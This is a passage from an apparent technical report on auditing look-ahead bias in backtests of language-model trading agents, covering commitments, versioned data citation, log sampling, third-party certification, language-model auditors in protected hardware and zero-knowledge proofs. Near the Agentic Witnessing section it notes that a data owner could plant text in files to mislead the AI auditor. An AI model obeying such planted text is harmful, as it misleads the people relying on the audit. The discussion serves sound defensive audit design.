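The judges relied on de-identification as one of several protections. OpenAI ran software over the conversations to remove names, contact details, passwords and similar information. Such software can leave a person identifiable from the rest of the text, such as the only surgeon in a small town. The judges also relied on the sample being small compared with the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, and on a protective order that restricted who could see the material and what they could do with it. Neither order required OpenAI to publish any conversations.

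The same approach would suit many audits, but removing a name changes a text's hash, so the auditor can't match the de-identified version to a commitment made from the original. The operator can add a second commitment for the de-identified version, but someone with access to both texts still has to confirm that only the personal details changed.

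## Documenting sources and versions when content cannot be kept

An operator that has to delete an article, or can't show it to anyone, can still record facts about it. For studies that can't log everything, Kong and colleagues ask for four items: the data sources, their versions, as-of metadata and the limits on disclosure. They don't define these items, so an entry such as "a news archive, latest version, 2024, proprietary" could meet the request and still be almost useless to an auditor.

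### The four items of the fallback record

| Item | Sufficient entry | Insufficient entry | Question the auditor can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Name of the archive, collection, article number and access route | "A leading news archive" | Who else holds this content? |
| Version | Version 1 of the article, captured at 18:00 on 9 May 2024 | "Downloaded in November 2026" | Which text did the model receive? |
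| As-of metadata | Query for the values known at 15:30 on 10 May 2024 | "2024 data" | Could the source have returned this at the decision time? |
| Disclosure limits | Text deleted when the licence ended, one article affected, any subscriber can still open it | "The data are proprietary" | Why is the content missing, and who could still supply it? |

The data source is where the content came from, described precisely enough for someone else to find it. A vendor's name is rarely enough, because one company may sell a live feed, a delayed feed and a price history adjusted for share splits, and these can give three different prices for the same minute.

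If a study chose its shares or documents by a rule, this entry should include the rule too. Xu and colleagues point out that FinCon, a trading system, considered only shares with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods. Because the FinCon paper includes the rule, readers can see that the choice of shares depended on news from the test period. Nobody has estimated how much this changed the returns.

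A version identifies one state of a changing source, such as a numbered release of a database. If a vendor has revised its data with later information, Kong and colleagues want researchers to model the revisions explicitly or treat the data as contaminated. Without the version, a reader can't tell whether the data had been revised this way.

The audit trail also needs to record each model's version. The paper on CryptoTrade, a cryptocurrency trading agent, explains the knowledge cutoff of GPT-3.5, but its experiments also use GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Of the 16 studies Xu and colleagues assessed, 11 disclosed nothing about what the model might already have known about the test period, and none disclosed this for every model and period it used.

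As-of metadata and versions are easy to confuse. If a database keeps old values, its November 2026 release can return the values as of 10 May 2024. The record needs both dates because the vendor may correct old values, and the same query would then return different values in a later release.

An as-of date can reveal a problem even when the content is missing. CryptoTrade justifies its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from 2 June 2024, but its main tests cover periods in 2023. The cryptocurrencies may have been chosen earlier and the values looked up afterwards, so the date doesn't prove look-ahead, but it gives readers a reason to ask when the choice was made.

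The disclosure limits entry explains what is missing, which rule keeps it out, and how someone could still get it. It should include the number of items affected, because "some articles omitted" could mean one or a thousand. The paper on TiMi, another trading system in the sample, refers to separate cost records but gives no access route, and Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain them. The paper also doesn't reconcile costs across its historical, simulated and live results.

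### What can stand in for the content

The four items describe the content, but an operator can often supply a closer substitute for it. The table ranks five substitutes by how much an auditor can usually check without relying on the operator.

| Rank | Substitute | What an auditor can verify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted excerpt | Whether these words contain later information | The operator picks a harmless passage |
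| 2 | Stable identifier with version | The full content, given access to the source | The source disappears, or changes under the same version number |
| 3 | Commitment | Whether content produced later is the content the operator fixed | Nobody has the content or the random value any more |
| 4 | As-of metadata alone | Whether the dates fit the decision time and each other | The dates are wrong |
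| 5 | Bare assertion | Who made the claim | The claim is false |

An excerpt ranks first because the auditor can read it immediately. But an excerpt from the opening of the edited article would include the strong demand for the company's products and omit the paragraph the newspaper added in June about the internal review. The auditor should ask how the operator chose the excerpt. The best choice is the passage that the retrieval software pasted into the prompt. If the software pasted 150 words and the licence allows quotations of 200, the excerpt can contain everything the model received from that article.

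The order can change. For example, an auditor who subscribes to the archive learns more from an identifier with a version than from an excerpt, since the identifier leads to the whole text. A commitment is useless until someone produces the content, so it works best with an identifier that leads to a copy.

As-of metadata alone is better than a statement such as "we used only point-in-time data" because readers can check the dates against each other. For example, if the archive issued an article's number in June, a recorded availability time in May must be wrong.

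Fonseca makes a similar criticism of reporting checklists, which record an author's statement that dates were used carefully but can't verify that the software complied. Kong and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers to attach to their papers, with evidence that every prompt, document, tool output and label existed at the decision time. This could be very useful if researchers include the evidence, but a ticked box alone is still only an assertion.

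### How quickly identifiers stop working

The Pew Research Center (2024) found in *When Online Content Disappears* that 38% of a sample of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023, an average loss of almost 5% a year.

For an auditor, a changed web page is a bigger problem than a missing one because the address still seems to work. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) compared web pages cited in scientific articles with archived copies from around the time of citation. The content had changed for about three quarters of the references. Many of the changes may have been trivial, but a reader who has only the address can't tell whether they were.

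Financial databases change too. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven downloads, from 2000 to 2007, of the same commercial database of analysts' share recommendations. From one download to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records differed. Some recommendations had changed, some records had appeared or vanished, and some no longer included the analyst's name. The changes weren't random, and they affected the results of backtests. An entry that gives only the database's name could therefore refer to any of the seven versions.

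Research papers can also become unavailable. In *Beyond Agent Architecture*, Yao and Zheng (2026) audited 30 studies of trading with language models. They excluded a system called Chain-of-Alpha because its preprint had been withdrawn, leaving no stable public manuscript to assess.

A citation can also go out of date while the paper remains online. In July 2026, Fonseca cited *Agentic Trading*, a survey by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), for the finding that only a small minority of studies document test periods that follow chronological order. In the survey's October revision, 50 of 80 studies do so. Both statements can be accurate, because the revision added 61 studies from a later search. But a reader who follows Fonseca's reference to the latest version will find a figure that seems to contradict him. Including the version number in the citation would prevent this confusion.

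### How a plain hash exposes short content

A recommendation, like a six-digit client number, has so few possible values that outsiders can work it out from its plain hash. If the asset manager wants to keep its agent's recommendation of "sell", "hold" or "buy" secret but publishes H(recommendation), a competitor can compute H("sell"), H("hold") and H("buy") and see which one matches.

Another subscriber with a copy of the archive could hash every article and find the one the agent read, even if its text is too long to guess. For an archive of 20 million articles, this would take 20 seconds at a million hashes a second, plus the time to read the files. If that subscriber is a competitor, they would then know which news the strategy relies on.

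#### Adding a secret random value

The random value in a commitment prevents this. If r is the secret random value and m the content, the commitment is:

c = H(r, m)

To open c later, the operator hands over r and m.

The competitor still knows that m is one of three words, but must now guess r as well. If r consists of 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Testing all of them for a single recommendation would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second.

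The operator also can't change the decision after committing to it. To open c as "hold" after committing to "sell", it would have to find another value r′ with H(r′, "hold") = H(r, "sell"), and no one knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

Two details of the implementation matter:

- **The random value needs a fixed length.** Suppose the software simply writes r and m one after the other, and r can have any length. If r is 73 and m is 0.95, it hashes "730.95". The operator could later claim that r was 7 and the figure was 30.95, and the hash would still match.
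- **Each item needs its own random value.** If the operator reuses one value, two identical recommendations produce identical commitments, so outsiders can see which decisions agree. Opening one commitment also reveals the value that protects the rest, and three guesses are enough again.

If the content is already public, a plain hash is the better choice, because anyone can check it without asking the operator for r.

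#### Why a commitment proves neither truth nor date

A commitment fixes content, whether or not the content is true. If the agent read $0.95 and the firm commits to $1.20, the commitment will still open correctly to $1.20. The operator could also commit separately to "sell", "hold" and "buy", wait to see how the share price moves, and open only the commitment that turned out to be right. The log format should therefore allow exactly one commitment for each field of each decision.

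The formula doesn't depend on time, so the firm can compute c in November 2026 and label it 10 May 2024. An outside timestamp would expose the false label, but like any stamp on the trace, it would show only the time the test ran.

### Citing a database that changes

For databases, a good identifier has to cover the particular rows that a query returned. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that develops ways to share research data, published a method for this in 2015. Instead of storing a copy of every result, the database stores enough to produce the result again:

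1. The database never overwrites a row. It keeps the old row and records when it added each row and when it replaced it.
2. When a researcher runs a query, the database saves the query, its time and a fixed order for sorting the rows.
3. It computes a hash of the sorted result.
4. It gives the saved query a permanent identifier, which the researcher cites.
5. Anyone with access can later run the query on the rows that were current at the saved time and compare the hashes.

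The sorting matters because the same rows in a different order produce a different hash. If the database moves to new software, its staff have to translate the saved queries and check that the hashes still match.

The company's earnings would look like this:

| Quarter | Earnings per share | Added | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | $1.20 | 2 May 2024 | 9 August 2024 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $0.95 | 9 August 2024 | Not replaced |

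A query for time t returns the row whose "added" date is no later than t and whose "replaced" date is after t. The row for 10 May 2024 contains $1.20, and the row for 12 November 2026 contains $0.95.

#### Applying the method to a licensed database

The method suits licensed data because the citation contains no licensed values. The asset manager could show an auditor the query and its identifier, and the auditor would run the query under a separate subscription. The query reveals which shares interest the firm, so the firm may want to hide it too and could record a commitment to it instead. If the result is a single figure, the firm should also replace the plain hash of the result with a commitment.

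However, the method is meant to reproduce research, and a matching result, like a matching replay, doesn't show temporal consistency. If the saved time is 12 November 2026, the auditor will get $0.95 again. To show what the agent could have known, the query also has to request the values as of 10 May 2024.

Even then, the auditor has to find out when the vendor started keeping old rows. If the vendor started in 2025 and loaded its older history then, it has no record of its own from May 2024. Any "added" time before 2025 is a reconstruction, which could be right but needs other evidence to support it, such as the company's public filing.

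Many vendors overwrite their data. If the licence permits storage, the firm can freeze its own extract and record a commitment to it. If not, it can record the query and a commitment to the result, but a later mismatch will show only that something changed.

### The restricted record for the invented sale

Suppose the auditor visits the asset manager in 2027. The firm's news licence has ended, so it has deleted the article. It is not allowed to show the auditor values from the database or the price feed, and it keeps its standing instructions to the agent secret. In this version of the sale, the agent used the original article, the restated earnings figure and the delayed price.

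The second column shows what the auditor can't see, and the rest is the record that the firm can share.

| Input | Missing content | Source | Version | As of | Disclosure limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | Report of strong demand | News archive, article number | Version 1, captured 9 May 2024 | 9 May 2024 | Deleted when licence ended; subscribers can read it |
| Search results | Titles and excerpts in ranked order | The archive's search service | Index version not disclosed | 12 November 2026 | Archive keeps its ranking secret |
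| Earnings | $0.95 | Vendor's table of latest values | Release of 11 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | No sharing; subscribers can query it |
| Price | $96 | Delayed feed, unadjusted history | File of 10 May 2024 | 15:30 on 10 May 2024 | No sharing; subscribers can query it |
| Prompt | Instructions, including the limit of 22 times earnings | The firm's test author | Final text of 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | Trade secret |
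| Model | Weights | Provider's hosted service | Exact version name | Training data to January 2026 | Provider's secret |

The log also contains a commitment for every input except the model's weights. The auditor can now go through the temporal checks.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the article version exist in time? | Passed | The archive's own version list confirms the capture on 9 May |
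| Was the search ranking free of later influence? | Undecidable | The index version is unknown |
| Was the earnings figure available in time? | Failed | The table holds only latest values, and the company restated this one on 9 August |
| Was the price available in time? | Passed | The 15:15 trade plus the 15-minute delay gives 15:30, and the vendor's catalogue confirms the file's date |
| Was the prompt free of later facts? | Undecidable | Someone wrote it in 2026, and the auditor can't read it |
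| Was the model free of later knowledge? | Undecidable | Its training data include the restatement period |
| Did the model receive the content that the record describes? | Undecidable | Nobody has opened the commitments |

The sale fails because one input came too late. The auditor established this from the record, the vendor's description of its table and the company's public restatement, without seeing the $0.95 figure. The failure is more reliable than the two passes. All three results depend on entries the firm wrote itself, but a firm has little reason to invent an entry that proves it used look-ahead.

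If the firm had asked for the earnings as of 10 May and the vendor's history confirmed $1.20, the sale would be undecidable instead of passing, because four checks would remain open. Three of them could be settled if the archive disclosed its index version, the firm let the auditor read the prompt, and someone opened the commitments. To settle the fourth, the check on the model, the firm would have to run the test again with a model whose training data ended earlier.

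The firm could also have avoided one restriction by having the agent take the earnings from the company's original report, which is public. The firm could then have shown the auditor both the figure and its filing time.

### What trading studies document in practice

Xia and colleagues reviewed 185 studies, of which 80 tested a system that makes trades. They recommend that future studies report seven groups of facts, which they label MR-1 to MR-7:

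- **MR-1:** how the study chose its assets, how it treated companies that later disappeared, and availability times for every kind of input
- **MR-2:** training and test periods in chronological order, with gaps between them where needed
- **MR-3:** the form of each decision, its time and the limits on the portfolio
- **MR-4:** when trades take place, at what prices and at what cost
- **MR-5:** checks for later information in the data, text and labels
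- **MR-6:** code, settings, random seeds and structured decision logs
- **MR-7:** for systems with several agents, their roles, their communication and the contribution of each

MR-1 covers part of the as-of metadata, and the logs in MR-6 could hold a decision trace. But no item covers the versions of data sources or an explanation of what was left out because of a licence. The survey also classes MR-6 as recommended, not essential, for every type of study, so a trading study could follow all the essential items and still leave an auditor with no trace of any decision.

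The survey counted how many of the 80 studies reported four basic facts. The first 19 studies come from a search up to March 2026, and the other 61 from a search covering March to September.

| Reported fact | First 19 studies | Later 61 studies | All 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological test periods | 2 (10.5%) | 48 (78.7%) | 50 (62.5%) |
| Trading costs | 1 (5.3%) | 46 (75.4%) | 47 (58.8%) |
| Choice of assets and treatment of failed companies | 1 (5.3%) | 47 (77.0%) | 48 (60.0%) |
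| When and how trades take place | 11 (57.9%) | 36 (59.0%) | 47 (58.8%) |

Xia and colleagues warn against reading this large apparent improvement as a trend. The first search covered several databases, while the second covered only one preprint server. They also audited a sample of the codes from the first search, but the later studies were coded only once. Much of the difference may come from the methods, since it would be odd for three practices to spread so quickly while the fourth stayed the same.

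The survey's own records are a good example of versioning. Its older codes remain available as dated snapshots, and the team logs corrections separately. On 3 October 2026, the team lowered the reproducibility grade of a system called Alpha² because its official repository contained pseudocode (an outline of a program) but no runnable code, so recording "code available" was not enough.

Yao and Zheng set a stricter standard for reporting, giving a study full marks on a point only if an informed reader could reconstruct the assumption or test how much it matters. They counted a mention without enough detail as partial, and anything they couldn't recover from the paper or its linked files as not reported. The points they coded included model versions, data availability, the release of prompts and controls on the timing of data. Overall, the 30 studies described the design of their agents more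 clearly than the assumptions behind their results.

The audit is limited because its search, which ended on 30 May 2026, was not meant to be exhaustive, and the second author checked the first author's codes instead of coding independently. Its standard is still useful for restricted records, because an operator can apply it to each entry before an auditor does. For example, "licensed price data" would count as partial at best.

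#### Fonseca's statement on data he may not release

Fonseca describes in unusual detail the market data he may not pass on. His public package contains artificial data in their place, along with the checker, the competing detectors, the test cases and the analysis plan. He had to replace only one of the 53 test cases, because the other 52 were artificial from the start.

He also specifies which results outsiders can reproduce. The package should reproduce the counts of missed leaks but not the growth in running time, which depends on the size and shape of the licensed data. For the results on real data, he gives the random seed and the version of the code.

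Of the four items, the statement covers disclosure limits excellently, but it omits the vendor's name, which release of the data was used, and the as-of date. Another subscriber to the same database therefore couldn't repeat the real-data test. Adding the missing details might not require releasing any licensed values.

This matters little for Fonseca's main claim, that a checking method works, because artificial data can test a method. It couldn't support a claim about one real decision, such as the sale, because no one can tell from artificial earnings which figure the agent read. His statement is also partly a promise, since he plans to deposit the package in a permanent public repository only after a journal accepts the paper.

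### The cost of point-in-time data

Documentation can't make unsuitable data suitable. Kong and colleagues try to answer the objection that strict requirements favour rich institutions. The objection concerns four kinds of data: accounts as companies first published them, histories of companies that left the market, archived disclosures and realistic trading data.

Their survey is only weak evidence of how serious this is. Each respondent could name only one obstacle, so some who chose the difficulty of getting point-in-time data may have found it difficult because of the price. More than half of the 112 people surveyed also left required questions unanswered.

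The objection is strongest for news archives and for prices of companies that no longer exist. It is weaker for company accounts and economic statistics in the United States, where the public filing system and the St. Louis Federal Reserve's archive of past data releases are free. It barely applies to the fallback record itself, because writing down a database's release and as-of date takes minutes, and a group that can afford only revised data can say that it used revised data.

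Kong and colleagues reply that such groups should narrow their claims, because a lower standard "democratizes error". They apply the same reasoning to early-stage research. Calling a test preliminary doesn't make its result achievable if the system used information that nobody had at the time.

The logic is sound, since the price of data doesn't affect what a test can show. Narrowing a claim can also be practical. Xu and colleagues explain that a study of a fixed set of assets needs less evidence than a claim about a whole market, provided the set is chosen before the test period. A small group could test an agent on ten shares from a list published in 2023, using free company filings from 2024, and claim only that the agent did well on those ten. Choosing ten familiar names in 2026 would not work, because it would favour companies that had prospered.

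The reply has two weaknesses. First, a narrow claim protects readers only if they notice how narrow it is, and people tend to repeat a headline return more often than its conditions. Second, it doesn't help a firm that has the right data but can't show them, since outsiders would find a narrower claim just as hard to check.

A better solution for restricted data is to report how much of the evidence outsiders have checked, separately from how much the study claims. If the asset manager reran the sale with the original $1.20, it could report that the archive and the vendors had confirmed the dates of the article, the earnings and the price. It could also report that only the firm had examined the prompt, and that nobody could rule out that the model had been trained on later information. Readers could then decide how far to trust the result.

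## How an independent auditor checks material that cannot be released

Readers can rely on an outside check of the evidence only to the extent that the checkers are independent. The asset manager could hire a friendly consultant, show them 20 decisions of its own choosing, and publish the report only if it was favourable. Even if everything in that report were true, readers would learn almost nothing about the other decisions.

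### What makes an auditor independent

Independence depends on who chooses the sample, who holds the keys, who pays, and who may publish.

An operator that picks the sample can leave out bad records, and one that controls the keys can refuse or delay a request. The keys include accounts, passwords and the random values that open cryptographic commitments. The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading economics journals, has the same problem with research data. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy* generally bars authors from offering data "upon request" if they would approve the requests themselves.

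An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. In *The role of third-party verification in research reproducibility*, Pérignon (2023) asks whether authors, readers, universities or research funders should pay for checks, and leaves the question open. The American Economic Association (AEA) pays its own team, so authors have no financial influence over the people who check their work. However, the AEA Data Editor warns of likely budget cuts in *impacts of aea data editing*.

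If the operator can veto publication, the auditor may be unable to warn anyone about a failure. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident wrote their own report, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, so they were only partly independent in this respect.

The AEA's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* sets rules for checking papers that use confidential data. The outside checker must have had no part in the project and must disclose any conflict of interest. The checker gets the code from the AEA's Data Editor instead of the author, works only from the written instructions, and reports the results and any help received to the Data Editor. Working only from the instructions also tests the documentation, because the instructions are inadequate if a stranger can't use them to find the data.

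### A random sample of committed records

The simplest check is to open some of the hidden records:

1. The operator fixes the log by giving its length and latest hash to a witness.
2. The auditor draws record numbers at random.
3. The operator hands over the content and random value of each selected record under a confidentiality agreement.
4. The auditor compares each record with its commitment and then applies the availability rule.

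The operator must make the log unalterable before it knows which records the auditor will choose. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how advance knowledge can undermine audits of a model's accuracy. A model whose provider knew the test data in advance passed with over 99% accuracy, but it got less than 30% right on fresh data of the same kind.

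If 2% of actions break the rule, a randomly chosen action is clean with probability 0.98. The probability that 150 are all clean is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the sample finds at least one breach with probability:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

This depends heavily on how common the breaches are, but hardly on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

| Actions that break the rule | Chance that a sample of 150 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
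|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |
| One action in a log of 10,000 | 1.5% | 9,500 |

A clean sample of 150 supports the claim that fewer than about 2% of actions break the rule, but not that none do. In a backtest, a single sale based on information that became available only later could account for most of the profit, so the auditor should check every decision that had a large effect on the returns and sample only from the rest.

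An auditor who samples a log in blocks, such as whole days, is more likely to miss breaches concentrated in a short period. For example, if a test covers 50 days with 100 actions each, and every action is a breach on the one day when someone loaded a revised database, breaches make up 2% of the total. A random sample of 150 actions from the whole log would find at least one about 95% of the time. Whole days are easier to read, because an action often makes sense only alongside the ones before it. But an auditor who reads three complete days has only a 6% chance of including the day with the breaches, despite examining twice as many actions.

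The calculation also holds only if the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor cannot judge half of them because a date is missing, the chance of finding a clear breach falls from 95% to 78%.

The operator can weaken the test further by failing to open some of the records. With a breach rate of 2%, a sample of 150 contains three breaches on average, so an operator that can claim a few files are lost can often produce a clean result. The auditor should count every unopened record as a failure unless the log already contained a reason, such as an expired licence. An operator that controls publication could also commission ten samples and publish only a clean one. At the same breach rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten is clean.

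At 20 minutes a record, checking 150 records takes 50 hours. The operator may also need permission to show the records to the auditor. The AEA Data Editor gives authors a sample letter for asking a data owner to let him use restricted data for the check, provided he doesn't publish the data and deletes them afterwards. An asset manager could send a similar request to the provider of its news archive.

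Sampling log entries by number cannot select an action that the software never logged, so the auditor still has to compare the log with outside records.

### Repeating the query at the vendor

An auditor with their own licence can often check the material without the operator's copy. They take the source, query, version and as-of date from the shareable log and run the query on their own account. The operator then supplies only the random value used in the commitment, so it discloses no licensed content. The auditor hashes that value with the vendor's answer and compares the result with the commitment.

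To check the earnings figure, the auditor would ask the vendor for the value known at 15:30 on 10 May 2024. If the vendor returns $1.20 and that value matches the commitment, the vendor's history supports the figure in the operator's record. The auditor must still trust that the vendor's dates are correct and that the operator's software committed to the figure the model received.

The hash comparison can fail for trivial reasons. "1.2" and "1.20" are the same number but have different hashes, so the log has to record the exact format. The auditor also needs the same product, since a live price feed won't return the same results as a delayed one. The main cost is the subscription, which could be high for a single audit but less of a burden for a firm that audits many users of the same database.

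#### When the vendor keeps no old versions

A vendor that overwrites its data can return only current values. Suppose the firm's record contains $1.20, which the firm says came from an extract it saved in May 2024, and the vendor now returns $0.95. An auditor can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the firm kept an honest copy of the original figure or someone falsified the record.

A match wouldn't help much either. If the record contains $0.95 and the vendor still returns $0.95, the figure probably hasn't changed since the test, but the match doesn't show that it was available in May 2024.

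Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026) encounter the same difficulty in *Aegon*, a design for recording AI systems' access to licensed content. Their system fetches some of the content again to verify its hash. They accept that this works for fairly static articles but may return something different for pages that change often, and they allow publishers of such pages to be exempt.

The auditor then has to look for another copy made at the time, perhaps from a subscriber who saved the table. For company earnings, the original public filing is usually enough to show which figure was available. For a licensed data series with no surviving copy, the auditor cannot determine this from the record alone.

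### A certifier inside the restricted environment

If the data can't leave a secure system, the auditor can work inside it. The American Economic Association (AEA) used to exempt papers with confidential data from having their code run. It ended this exemption in its *Member Announcement* of July 2019 and said its Data Editor would try to arrange a check by someone who already had access. Vilhuber (2025), in *Best Practices for Reproducible Science*, reports about a dozen such outside checks a year. By comparison, the AEA's own team handles roughly 400 articles a year, mostly with undergraduates who have had about 20 hours of training.

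France has a more permanent arrangement. CASD, a public data centre, gives researchers secure access to detailed records about people and companies from the national statistics office, ministries and other bodies. Since 2019 it has worked with cascad, a non-profit agency that Pérignon co-founded to certify research results.

According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, a researcher sends cascad the paper, the code, and a file that lists the datasets, software and software versions. CASD then opens a temporary virtual machine that contains the code and the confidential data. A reviewer accredited by the French committee on statistical confidentiality runs the code and tries to reproduce every table and figure. If the reviewer succeeds, the researcher receives a certificate. The data stay at CASD, but the paper and code go into a public repository unless the researcher objects.

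*Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the reviewer works on a copy of the same raw data that the researcher used. The partners then seal and archive the whole environment, so if a dispute arises, someone with permission can return to the exact data and code behind the certificate.

The process takes 15 to 30 days. The agency charges €500 for each certification. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time a project uses it and charges €2,000 for each later certification, so each of those costs €2,500 in total.

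A specialist agency can spread its costs over many papers. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals. Without cascad, each journal would have needed accreditation to check its own articles. He also cites an estimate that larger scale could cut the average cost of a check from $763 to $330. Apart from getting access, the tasks that take the most time are rebuilding the author's software setup and finding the results in the output.

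These checks often fail even when everyone has the right data. In one project, 168 research teams answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. When cascad reran their code on the raw data, it got identical results only 52% of the time. Results from teams with better coding skills were reproduced more often, but neither the researchers' seniority nor their peer review scores predicted whether their results could be reproduced.

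That experiment involved ordinary statistical code. Exact matches would be harder to get from a language-model agent, and a frozen replay would check only the calculation of returns. A more promising idea, from the TRACE project, is to certify the original run so that nobody has to repeat it. The computing facility would sign the code and results together with a record of how the code was run. If the asset manager owned the facility, it would be certifying its own run.

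A successful rerun also doesn't show that a backtest is free of look-ahead. Pérignon points out that a verifier doesn't check whether authors manipulated or invented their data, or whether the code does what the paper describes. An agent that read the restated $0.95 would pass a check that only compared results. The certifier of a backtest also needs to read the hidden documents and check every availability time. Outsiders then have to trust the certifier's competence and the data centre's assurance that the files are the ones from the original test.

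### Software auditors in protected hardware

A news archive might refuse to let outsiders read its articles but accept software that reads them and reveals only its findings. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) proposes such a system, with an auditor between the data owner's software and an outside party that asks questions. The auditor is a language-model agent that runs in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that keeps its contents private.

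An audit works like this:

1. The owner hashes every file, signs the list of hashes and starts the auditor.
2. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the auditor's program, whose source code everyone can inspect.
3. The outside party, using its own language model, breaks a broad question into small ones that have a true-or-false answer.
4. The auditor lists, searches and reads files to answer each question. If a file doesn't match its hash, the audit stops.
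5. A filter lets the auditor return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
6. The owner's software and the auditor sign a hash chain of everything they exchanged.

The auditor also writes a full explanation of its reasoning and encrypts it so that only the owner can read it. The owner can present it later, for example in court.

#### How much the answers can reveal

An answer with four possible values carries at most two bits of information. With a limit of 40 questions, the outside party can learn at most 80 bits in a session, which is far too little to reconstruct a news article.

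The limit gives much less protection to short secrets. Suppose the firm wants to hide its rule to sell above 22 times earnings. If the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, anyone can find it with ten questions such as "is it above 500?", because each answer halves the remaining range. Rowstron suggests that the owner could also approve each question in advance. That would stop such a search but give the operator some control over what the auditor examines.

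#### The test on 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. He asked five broad questions about each codebase. The outside party's model turned these into 23 to 54 small questions per codebase, and a complete audit took about 20 to 85 minutes.

Two broad questions were whether the code implemented what the paper described and whether the paper's results came from that code. With the correct papers, 37 of the 42 answers were "yes". Rowstron inspected the other five and thought they were right. When he supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

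The other three questions, about completeness, general quality and cryptography, didn't depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron's own figure of less than 20% fits only if the total includes the answers to all five questions. He found that most of the changed answers were borderline cases.

He also gave a separate coding tool full access to the papers and code. Its answers differed from the auditor's on 11 of the 105 questions, none of them about whether the paper matched the code. In one case the auditor had reported insecure, home-made cryptography, but the tool found only a standard library. The agreement on the other answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tool and the auditor both used models from Google's Gemini family, and nobody checked every answer by hand.

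The system is therefore better suited to narrow factual questions than to judgements. For the invented sale, the outside party could ask whether the article mentions a review of the first-quarter accounts, or whether any document refers to an event after 10 May 2024. It would learn, without reading the edited article, that the article contained later information.

Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he simulated it, and the experiment did not test the protection itself. He also ran the auditor on an outside model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which received material from the files. A licence that forbids sending articles to third parties would rule this out. A smaller model could run entirely inside the hardware, but he gives no results for one.

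The owner could also plant text in the files to mislead the auditor. The signed record would preserve the evidence, but someone would have to look for it. The hashes can only reveal changes made after the audit starts, so the auditor has to compare them with commitments from the original run to know that the firm didn't replace the article before then.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A language-model auditor can make mistakes, whereas a mathematical proof can leave almost no doubt about a calculation. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe how this works for a model's answer. Whoever runs the model publishes a commitment to its weights, θ, and another to its input, x. They then publish the answer, y, with a proof that

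y = f_θ(x)

where f_θ is the model with those weights. The auditor checks the proof against the two commitments and the answer.

For the sale, a valid proof would show that the committed model produced the order from the committed prompt. This would be much stronger evidence than a test of whether a hosted service had changed. But the asset manager doesn't have the weights, so the model provider would have to produce the proof.

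#### What a proof costs

Checking a proof usually takes little computation, but producing one for a language model takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model, according to Allen and colleagues. If it took a thousand times longer, a reply generated in ten seconds would need almost three hours to prove. Long inputs require especially heavy computation, which is a problem for agents that read whole articles. Allen and colleagues consider even the newer tools early-stage and not yet able to replace an ordinary high-volume service.

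Most of these systems also round the model's numbers to simplify its arithmetic, so the answer in the proof can differ from the one the normal service would give. This matters if "sell" and "hold" are nearly tied.

A method that needs less computation checks randomly chosen parts of the model's calculation and adds only milliseconds. It can detect when a provider runs a different model from the one it advertised, but it doesn't yet fully protect against a provider that fabricates the whole calculation.

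Proofs about dates would be much easier because they need only simple comparisons. The firm could commit to the time each input became available and prove that all these times fall before 15:30 on 10 May 2024, without revealing the times.

#### Why a valid proof can contain a false date

A proof about dates shows only that the committed dates satisfy the rule. If the firm commits to the June version of the article with a date of 9 May, the proof is still valid because the committed date is earlier than the decision time. Similarly, a proof of the model's calculation does not check the prompt, so it can be valid whether the prompt contains $1.20 or $0.95.

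Other techniques can prove that a program fetched data from a particular website. As Allen and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the data are correct. A fetch in November 2026 also can't show what the website contained in May 2024.

In principle, these proofs could also help auditors assess the knowledge in a model's weights. In a scheme called ZkAudit, a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request further proofs about the data, such as the latest date of any document, though the dates themselves would still come from the developer. Proofs of training are further from practical use than proofs of a model's answers, because training takes vastly more computation than answering a prompt.

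More generally, as Luck and colleagues argue, cryptographic guarantees depend on assumptions that real deployments may not meet.

### Ledgers of licensed access

Evidence of when an operator obtained a document has to come from someone involved at the time. In Aegon (April 2026), a broker between publishers and AI companies keeps this evidence.

An AI company asks a broker for a licence to read an article. The broker issues a signed digital token and records the transaction in a ledger protected by a Merkle tree. The publisher checks the token, delivers the article, and adds a hash of what it delivered. The AI company's software then reports when it fetched the article, split it into passages, retrieved a passage or cited one. An auditor can ask for proof that a particular transaction is in the ledger without seeing the article.

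The company could backdate its own reports, so the broker records when each one arrives and flags long delays. If a report with the article's hash arrived at 14:00, the company had that text by then. This would be good evidence that the article was available for a live decision at 15:30. If the report arrived at 16:00, the company might still have had the text before the decision, but the auditor would need other evidence of that.

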